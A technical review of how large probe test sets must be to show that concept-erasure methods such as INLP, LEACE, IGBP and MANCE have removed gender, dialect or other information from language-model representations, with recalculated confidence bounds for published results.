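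An equivalence test that covers every possible probe must wrongly pass the second kind of vectors at most 5% of the time, whatever the table contains. Samples of the two kinds of vectors differ only when a code repeats, which happens in about 0.5% of samples, so the test can pass the perfectly erased vectors at most about 5.5% of the time. With more codes, this limit falls towards 5%, which is hardly better than ignoring the data and passing 5% of erasers at random.

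Even when the distribution stays the same as the sample grows, no method of estimating the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible predictor, can guarantee how fast its estimates will improve. Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) prove this in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*. For any estimation method and any sequence of error targets that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution for which the method's average error is at least as large as the target at infinitely many sample sizes.

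Learning is no easier than estimation. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) show that if a family of classifiers has infinite VC dimension, then for every sample size and learning method there is a distribution on which the method's expected error stays above a fixed constant, even though some classifier in the family labels it perfectly. Training a more flexible probe therefore doesn't solve the problem in general.

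Testing directly whether the vectors are independent of the concept has the same limit. *Optimal rates for independence testing via $U$-statistic permutation tests* (2020) shows that in infinite-dimensional problems, no valid test has useful power against every form of dependence of a given, sufficiently small size. The paper therefore assumes that the dependence is smooth. Controlling false positives does not require this assumption, because a permutation test compares the data with shuffled copies of itself.

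Simai and colleagues ran a permutation test on their tweets. They used a measure of dependence called HSIC, which, with a suitable kernel, is zero in the whole population only if the code and the concept are independent. For each sample size, they tested 20 separate subsamples at the 5% level:

| Examples per subsample | Rejections, tweets labelled for mentions | Rejections, tweets labelled for sentiment |
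|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Before erasure, the test rejected independence every time. Erasure reduced held-out HSIC by a factor of at least 84 on one collection and 67 on the other. But the codes were still not independent of the dialect, and someone who stopped at 1,000 examples could easily have concluded that they were.

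### When the obstacle is computation

Belrose and colleagues raise a different worry in a footnote to *LEACE*. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the concept in encrypted form. Suppose each vector includes the person's gender, encrypted using a secret 128-bit key and fresh random numbers so that the encrypted text never repeats. Anyone with the key can read the gender perfectly, but if the encryption is sound, no feasible probe without it does noticeably better than chance.

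Here 150 labelled examples are enough to identify the key, because almost certainly only the correct one of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys would label them all correctly. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every key and keep the one that fits. With the table of a trillion codes, computing power would not help, because the attacker would learn nothing from the sample about codes outside it.

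This limits what anyone can prove, but such a leak is unlikely in practice because nobody deliberately encrypts gender in a language model's vectors. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, it is generally intractable to protect a concept against all nonlinear attackers without destroying useful information.

### Why a bound for named probes is still useful

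Few users of erased vectors could exploit a table of a trillion codes or an unknown encryption key. An evaluator usually cares about what a particular kind of user could do. For this reason, *LEACE* defines guardedness relative to a family of predictors. If no predictor in a sufficiently expressive family can beat a constant guess, a model that receives the vectors can't use the concept either. An employer who will only run logistic regression needs a bound only for linear classifiers, because a neural network's success would not change the employer's risk.

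When anyone can download the vectors, the evaluator has to guess what attackers will try. The evaluator should therefore state which types of probe, settings, number of training labels and computing budget the bound covers, and whether it assumes the attacker knows the eraser. Simai and colleagues tested the effect of knowing the eraser on several methods that shift a language model's internal vectors from "toxic" towards "non-toxic". After one of them, called MiMiC, new probes identified toxic prompts with 71.3% accuracy, where chance is 50%. When the attacker first reversed MiMiC's published formula, accuracy rose to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% on the original vectors. MiMiC only stretches, rotates and shifts the vectors, so a neural network's first layer could in principle have learned to undo it. The 13.6-point difference therefore came from what the probes learned in training rather than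 from a limit on the functions they could represent.

### What assumptions buy

To bound every possible probe, an evaluator must restrict either the vectors or the distributions that could have produced them. *FARE* (2022) restricts the vectors by using a decision tree to produce coarse representations, then calculates a high-probability upper bound on the unfairness of any classifier later trained on them.

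This can work because a tree that sorts biographies into 100 groups and reveals only the group reduces every possible probe to a choice of "woman" or "man" for each group. Suppose 100,000 balanced examples fall evenly into the groups and no information about the concept remains. The probe that best fits the sample will score about 51.3%, and adding 1.645 standard errors gives an upper bound of about 0.015 on the excess of any probe. The drawback is that people in the same group also become indistinguishable for every other purpose. *FARE* nevertheless reports trade-offs between fairness and accuracy similar to those of earlier methods without practical guarantees.

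Adding noise is an alternative. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, study the largest gap that any classifier could produce between two groups in its rate of "yes" answers. On balanced data, this gap is twice the excess accuracy. They show that no sample can reliably estimate it when the encoder gives every input its own distinct representation, which is essentially the table of codes again. If the encoder adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each number, the average shortfall of a suitable estimate is at most

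$$2\exp\!\left(\frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_0}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}\right),$$

where R is the length of the longest vector before the noise and n₀ and n₁ are the two group sizes. The limit doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, and it shrinks with the square root of the sample.

Because of the exponential term, the limit rises quickly as the noise shrinks. With 50,000 examples in each group, it is about 3 percentage points if σ equals R and 13 points if σ is half of R. At a quarter of R, it exceeds 100 points and is useless. For vectors of 768 numbers, noise with σ = R is typically 28 times as long as the longest vector. In their experiments, though, Gitiaux and Rangwala did not find that adding noise reduced accuracy on later tasks more than competing methods did.

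Other researchers leave the vectors unchanged and assume that the concept's probability changes smoothly from one vector to the next, which rules out an arbitrary table. Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003) use such an assumption for the regression version of the problem in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*. Smoothness helps little in high dimensions. *Learning to Benchmark* (2019) analyses an estimator of the Bayes error whose typical error is guaranteed to shrink at least as fast as N^(−γ/(γ+d)), where γ measures smoothness and d is the number of dimensions. With γ = 1 and only 10 dimensions, halving this bound on the estimator's error takes 2,048 times as many examples, compared with four times for a fixed probe.

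The problem is easy under the much stronger assumption in *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* that both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. The best possible predictor is then linear, so a bound on the difference between the class means covers every probe. But LEACE-erased vectors can violate this assumption badly. On He and colleagues' photographs, for example, neural networks did far better than linear probes.

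## How large are the test sets in published erasure papers, and what can they exclude?

The probe test sets in published erasure papers range from 300 examples to tens of thousands. A few thousand examples are enough to exclude an excess accuracy of 2 or 3 percentage points, but rarely 1 point. Readers usually have to calculate such bounds themselves, because the papers seldom give an interval for the probe's score and sometimes do not state the size of the test set.

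### Six papers from 2020 to 2026

The oldest method, INLP (iterative nullspace projection) by Ravfogel and colleagues, trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) replaces the repeated deletions with a single one along the difference between the two class means. RLACE, another linear method from 2022, chooses what to delete by training the eraser against a linear classifier.

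Two more erasers followed in 2023. *LEACE* introduced a linear method, and *Shielded Representations*, by Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, introduced a nonlinear one called IGBP. IGBP trains a neural-network probe, moves each vector to the probe's decision boundary, and repeats. The newest methods, Obliviator (Akbari and colleagues) and MANCE (Avitan and colleagues), are also nonlinear. MANCE uses a neural-network probe too, but it moves a vector only in directions in which similar unedited vectors vary. The variant MANCE++ applies LEACE and removes the two directions in which the spread of the two classes differs most before running MANCE.

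The table below covers these methods because later papers build on the early methods and the recent methods have the strongest reported nonlinear erasure. It omits other work, such as the eraser by Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham and the experiments by He and colleagues.

Some papers refer to another paper for their data. The gendered words come from Ravfogel and colleagues, who took the 150,000 most common words and kept the 7,500 whose vectors lean furthest towards "he" and the 7,500 that lean furthest towards "she". They set aside 30% of these, or 4,500 words, for testing. Ravfogel and colleagues also balanced the tweets between African-American and Standard American English. The 53.7% baseline for biographies is the majority share that Simai and colleagues report.

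| Data and eraser | Probe | Test examples | Rarer class | Baseline | Score after erasure | Upper bound on excess, in points (calculated here) | Smallest detectable excess, in points (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, INLP | Linear | 4,500 | about 2,250 | 50% | 49.3% | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Words, INLP | Neural network | 4,500 | about 2,250 | 50% | 85.0% | 35.9 | 1.9 |
| Words, mean projection | Linear | 4,500 | about 2,250 | 50% | 50.6% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
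| Words, mean projection | Neural network | 4,500 | about 2,250 | 50% | 81.6% | 32.6 | 1.9 |
| Words, RLACE | Linear | 4,500 | about 2,250 | 50% | 53.8% ± 1.4 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| Words, IGBP | Linear | 4,500 | about 2,250 | 50% | 56.6% ± 4.3 | 7.8 | 1.9 |
| Words, IGBP | Kernel | 4,500 | about 2,250 | 50% | 69.9% ± 2.8 | 21.0 | 1.9 |
| Tweets, RLACE | Neural network | 8,000 | about 4,000 | 50% | 61.9% ± 1.7 | 12.8 | 1.4 |
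| Tweets, IGBP | Neural network | 8,000 | about 4,000 | 50% | 56.5% ± 3.6 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Biographies, INLP | None | 98,344 | about 45,500 | 53.7% | | | 0.4 |
| Biographies, LEACE | Linear | | | | "random accuracy" | | |
| Biographies, IGBP | Neural network | 43,000 | about 19,900 | 53.7% | 69.7% ± 2.6 | 16.4 | 0.6 |
| Biographies and tweets, Obliviator | Best of several | | | | "close to" chance | | |
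| Biographies, MANCE++ | Neural network | 2,400 | about 1,100 | 53.7% | 1.0 point above baseline | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Sycophancy, MANCE++ | Neural network | 2,400 | about 1,060 | 56.0% | 56.0% | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Safety, MANCE++ | Neural network | 2,400 | | | 0.2 points above baseline | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| CelebA, MANCE++ | Neural network | 300 | varies | varies | | | 7.2 |

The upper bounds are at 95% confidence, and the smallest detectable excess assumes 80% power. Both calculations assume that the baseline is known exactly and that the test examples are independent. The numbers after ± are standard deviations over five runs. The papers report no other uncertainty for the scores in the table. The RLACE rows come from Iskander and colleagues' experiments. The MANCE++ scores for text are averages over 13 language models, and their bounds are too low because of how Avitan and colleagues chose which results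 to report.

Ravfogel and colleagues used the largest test set, 98,344 biographies, to measure how well a classifier predicts professions and how much its errors differ between women and men. They did not report how well a probe could still predict gender.

### A large test set: IGBP on 43,000 biographies

After IGBP, a neural network with two hidden layers predicted gender from BERT's vectors with an average accuracy of 69.72%, compared with 99.32% before erasure. The observed excess over the 53.7% baseline is 16.0 points. The standard error is

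$$\sqrt{\frac{0.697\times 0.303}{43{,}000}} = 0.0022,$$

or 0.22 points. Adding 1.645 standard errors puts the upper bound at 16.4 points, and subtracting them gives a lower bound of 15.7. The test set measures the leak very precisely, and the leak is large.

The size of Iskander and colleagues' test set is uncertain. They say they follow De-Arteaga and colleagues' split, as Ravfogel and colleagues do, but they list 43,000 test biographies instead of about 98,000. The three parts of their split add up to 337,000 biographies, although they describe a collection of 394,000. If the test set has about 98,000 biographies, the standard error falls from 0.22 to 0.15 points, which makes no practical difference to a leak of 16 points.

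Accuracy varied across five random initialisations with a standard deviation of 2.56 points, almost 12 times the standard error from the test set. The bound of 16.4 points therefore applies to the average of these five erasers on new biographies. If accuracy is normally distributed across runs, the upper bound is about 18.5 points for the method's long-run average and about 22 points for one further eraser. The last bound is the most relevant to someone who plans to release a single eraser, but they can improve on it by testing that eraser.

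### A few thousand examples: mean projection on gendered words

A linear probe got 50.6% of the 4,500 test words right after mean projection. That is 2,277 words, or 27 more than half. The standard error is 0.75 points, and a guessing probe would score at least this high about 21% of the time. The upper bound is

$$0.6 + 1.645\times 0.75 \approx 1.8 \text{ points}.$$

The lower bound is −0.6, so the result would pass an equivalence test with a tolerance of 2 points in either direction but fail one with a tolerance of 1 point. An 80% chance of excluding 1 point requires about 15,500 test words, more than the whole list contains. A longer list would have to include words with weaker gender associations, and so would test a somewhat different concept.

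Haghighatkhah and colleagues compare their 50.6% with the 50.51% that INLP reached after 14 rounds. The difference is about four words, and they sensibly treat the two methods as equally good at removing linear information.

The bound may also be a little too narrow because the words are not entirely independent. In the word vectors that Iskander and colleagues examined, the nearest neighbour of "period" is "periods", and the nearest neighbour of "markers" is "marker". A random split can place one form in the training set and the other in the test set, and a probe tends to treat both forms alike.

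A bigger problem is that INLP's score on the same words differs between papers. Ravfogel and colleagues report 49.3%, Haghighatkhah and colleagues 50.51%, and Iskander and colleagues 55.03%. Even two unrelated probes that guessed at random would typically differ by only about 1 point on these 4,500 words, so the choice of test words can't explain a gap of almost 6 points. The gap must come from differences in the number of rounds, the probe's settings or the code.

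The disagreement is far greater for a nonlinear probe. In a footnote, Ravfogel and colleagues write that a support vector machine with a radial kernel "achieves random accuracy" after INLP. Iskander and colleagues trained the same type of classifier and got 94.4% accuracy.

### Spread over runs is a different kind of uncertainty

The numbers after ± show how much a score varies when researchers repeat the fitting and training with new random starting values. Every run uses the same test examples, so if those examples happen to be unusually easy, all five scores will tend to be too high, and the ± figures do not include this error.

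Iskander and colleagues' results on the gendered words show how far apart the two kinds of uncertainty can be:

| Eraser | Linear probe's accuracy | Standard deviation over five runs | Standard error from the test words (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernelised concept erasure | 60.01% | 0.03 points | 0.73 points |
| INLP | 55.03% | 1.29 points | 0.74 points |
| IGBP | 56.56% | 4.25 points | 0.74 points |

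For the kernel method, repeating the experiment changed the answer for about one word in 4,500. A reader who took the 0.03 as the margin of error would underestimate the uncertainty by a factor of more than 20. Making the same assumption for IGBP would overstate the error from the test set almost sixfold, but it would correctly suggest that the eraser gives very uneven results.

An evaluator can estimate the uncertainty in a method's average performance over new runs and new test data by adding the variances from these two sources. IGBP's five runs on tweets have a standard deviation of 3.57 points, so their average has a standard error of 3.57/√5, or 1.6 points. The 8,000 test tweets contribute a standard error of about 0.55 points. The combined standard error is √(1.6² + 0.55²), or 1.7 points. More test tweets would hardly reduce this, whereas 20 runs instead of five would reduce it to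 about 1 point.

Iskander and colleagues use significance tests to compare erasers, printing the best biography or tweet result in bold if it differs significantly from the next best. Such a test can show that IGBP leaves less behind than INLP, but not how close either is to chance. Akbari and colleagues base their curves on five runs. They report the highest accuracy among several nonlinear probes, so one weak probe is less likely to make an eraser look good.

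### How MANCE counts an eraser as "at chance"

Avitan and colleagues count an eraser as reaching chance if the probe's test accuracy is within 0.5 percentage points of the majority guess. They apply this rule to 39 text settings, which pair 13 language models with three concepts (gender, sycophancy and safety). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each setting has 2,400 test examples, so 0.5 points is 12 correct answers.

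That threshold is half the standard error, which is 1.0 point on 2,400 examples for a probe that splits its answers about evenly. At a single step fixed in advance, a probe with no information would meet the rule only about 39% of the time, and a probe with a true excess of 1 point would meet it 25% of the time. The rule therefore does little to distinguish complete erasure from erasure that leaves a small amount of information.

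But Avitan and colleagues do not fix the step in advance. MANCE runs for 60 rounds, and they report whichever one scores closest to the majority guess on the test set, within a budget for lost accuracy on other concepts. This makes the rule much easier to meet:

| True excess at every step | At chance at one fixed step | At chance at the best of ten independent steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 39% | 99% |
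| 1 point | 25% | 94% |
| 2 points | 7% | 50% |
| 3 points | 0.7% | 7% |

The rounds share their test examples and each round edits the vectors from the last one, so 60 rounds amount to fewer than 60 independent attempts. Even so, the published scores look much too close to chance to be unselected. In the 37 settings where MANCE++ stays within a 3-point budget, its reported scores differ from the majority guess by an average of only 0.1 points, or about two answers out of 2,400. A probe that was guessing would typically differ by about 0.8 points. Choosing the closest of about a dozen independent scores in each setting would be enough to bring the average down to 0.1.

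A bound that holds whichever of the 60 rounds was picked needs a standard-error multiplier of about 3.14 instead of 1.645, which puts it 3.2 points above the reported excess. For a model with the average gender excess of 1.0 point, the bound rises from 2.7 to 4.2 points. Choosing the round on validation data would have avoided the need for the larger multiplier.

The differences may also be this small because the probe nearly always predicts the majority class, which keeps its accuracy near the baseline even if a leak remains. In the sycophancy data, the rarer class makes up 44% of the examples. If probe scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, a probe with an AUC of 0.55 could beat the majority guess by only about 0.4 points of accuracy. It would count as performing at chance, although it would reach about 53.5% accuracy on balanced data.

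The probe in these tests is also fairly weak. It has 128 hidden units and trains for at most 200 steps, while the probe that MANCE uses to guide its edits has 512 hidden units and trains for 800. Both probes are trained on the same 7,200 examples, so the test probe may fail to detect information that new vectors still contain.

The large differences that Avitan and colleagues found still stand. On gender, LEACE followed by the removal of two further directions left an average leak of 14.8 points, and the full MANCE++ procedure reduced it to 1.0. Neither test noise nor the choice of round could plausibly create a gap of almost 14 points, but it is uncertain whether the last point or two of leakage is gone.

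The averages also need careful reading because Avitan and colleagues leave out settings in which an eraser exceeds the budget, and two of their tables treat Obliviator differently. With a budget of 1 point, Obliviator's average leak is 0.0 over 13 settings in one table and 4.3 points over all 39 in the other. The second table also shows that Obliviator reached chance in exactly 13 settings, so the first average may cover only its successes.

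### 300 photographs per attribute

For CelebA, Avitan et al. tested each of the 40 attributes on 300 photographs. For a balanced attribute, the standard error is 2.9 points, and the smallest excess over chance detectable with 80% power is 7.2 points. If a probe scored exactly 50%, the upper bound on its excess would still be 4.7 points. By comparison, He et al. had about 32,000 test photographs in each fold.

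The 0.5-point rule now allows a difference of only one photograph. A probe that guessed evenly on a balanced attribute would meet the rule about 14% of the time at a fixed round. Yet in the harder of two versions of the experiment, MANCE++ stayed within a 1-point budget for 19 attributes and reached chance on 15 of them. The choice of round and probes that mostly predict the majority class can both contribute to this higher rate.

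LEACE, INLP and IGBP left average leaks of 4 to 7 points on these photographs. An average over many attributes has a much smaller error than a single score, so the finding that these methods leave more behind than MANCE++ is reasonably secure, but a claim about one attribute, such as "smiling", is not.

### Groups within the test set

A large test set can still contain few examples from the groups that matter. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a classifier may be able to predict gender among nurses even when it can't do so across the biographies as a whole, so each round of their method trains its classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession.

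Checking the result within professions takes far more data. There are 28 of them, and the following figures assume that they are equally common and that half the people in each are women:

| Biographies in the test set | Average per profession | Smallest detectable excess within one profession |
|---|---|---|
| 98,344 | 3,500 | 2.1 points |
| 43,000 | 1,540 | 3.2 points |
| 2,400 | 86 | 13 points |

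Real professions differ widely in size and in their share of women, so the results for many of them would be worse than this. With MANCE's 2,400 biographies, an evaluator could miss a leak of 10 points among nurses.

### Missing sizes, intervals and power calculations

Two of the six papers give no test size for their probes in the main text. *LEACE* shows gender accuracy after erasure only in a figure, and describes it as "random accuracy (perfect erasure)". In another experiment, the paper erased part-of-speech information from language models and evaluated them on about 4.2 million tokens, but it measured how much worse the models became at predicting text, not whether a probe could still identify the parts of speech.

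Akbari and colleagues continue erasing until the probe's accuracy is "close to" the majority share. A score exactly at that share would limit the probe's true excess over it to less than 0.3 points with 98,344 test biographies, but only to less than 2.6 points with 1,000. The missing test-set size matters less for their comparisons with earlier methods, which stopped 8 to 14 points short of full erasure, because even 1,000 examples are enough to reliably detect a difference from chance of about 4 points.

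Haghighatkhah and colleagues publish 95% confidence intervals for how well distances between word vectors match human judgements of similarity. They produced these intervals by repeating random projections 500 times. They publish no intervals for their probe accuracies.

None of the six papers reports a power calculation in its main text, and none tests whether a probe's excess is below a tolerance. Apart from MANCE's rule, the closest thing to a tolerance is a stopping condition in *Shielded Representations*, whose method, IGBP, stops once a newly trained probe is within 2 points of the majority guess, or earlier if accuracy on the main task has fallen by more than 2%. On 39,000 development biographies the standard error is about 0.25 points, so the 2-point limit is much larger than the sampling error. The final test used a larger network and still found a leak of 16 points.

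A power calculation would have been simple for MANCE. With 2,400 examples, an evaluator has an 80% chance of excluding an excess of 2.5 points if no concept information is left. Showing that the excess is within 0.5 points of zero, as the at-chance rule suggests, takes about 86,000 examples. The biography test split that Ravfogel and colleagues used is large enough. A bigger test would need more computing time, since MANCE repeats its search for similar vectors for every example in every round, but Avitan and colleagues could have used it only for the final eraser in a few settings.

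Early papers also treated nonsignificant results as evidence of absence. Ravfogel and colleagues used the Word Embedding Association Test, which checks, for example, whether career words lie closer to men's names than to women's. Three versions of the test gave p-values of 0.855, 0.302 and 0.761 after INLP, and Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the strong association "no longer exists". Haghighatkhah and colleagues note that the word sets contain only eight words each, so the test could easily miss a moderate association.

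Iskander and colleagues ran the three comparisons after INLP and got p-values from 0.007 to 0.016, all significant. Their table marks a higher p-value as better. By that standard, shorter word lists alone can improve an eraser's result.
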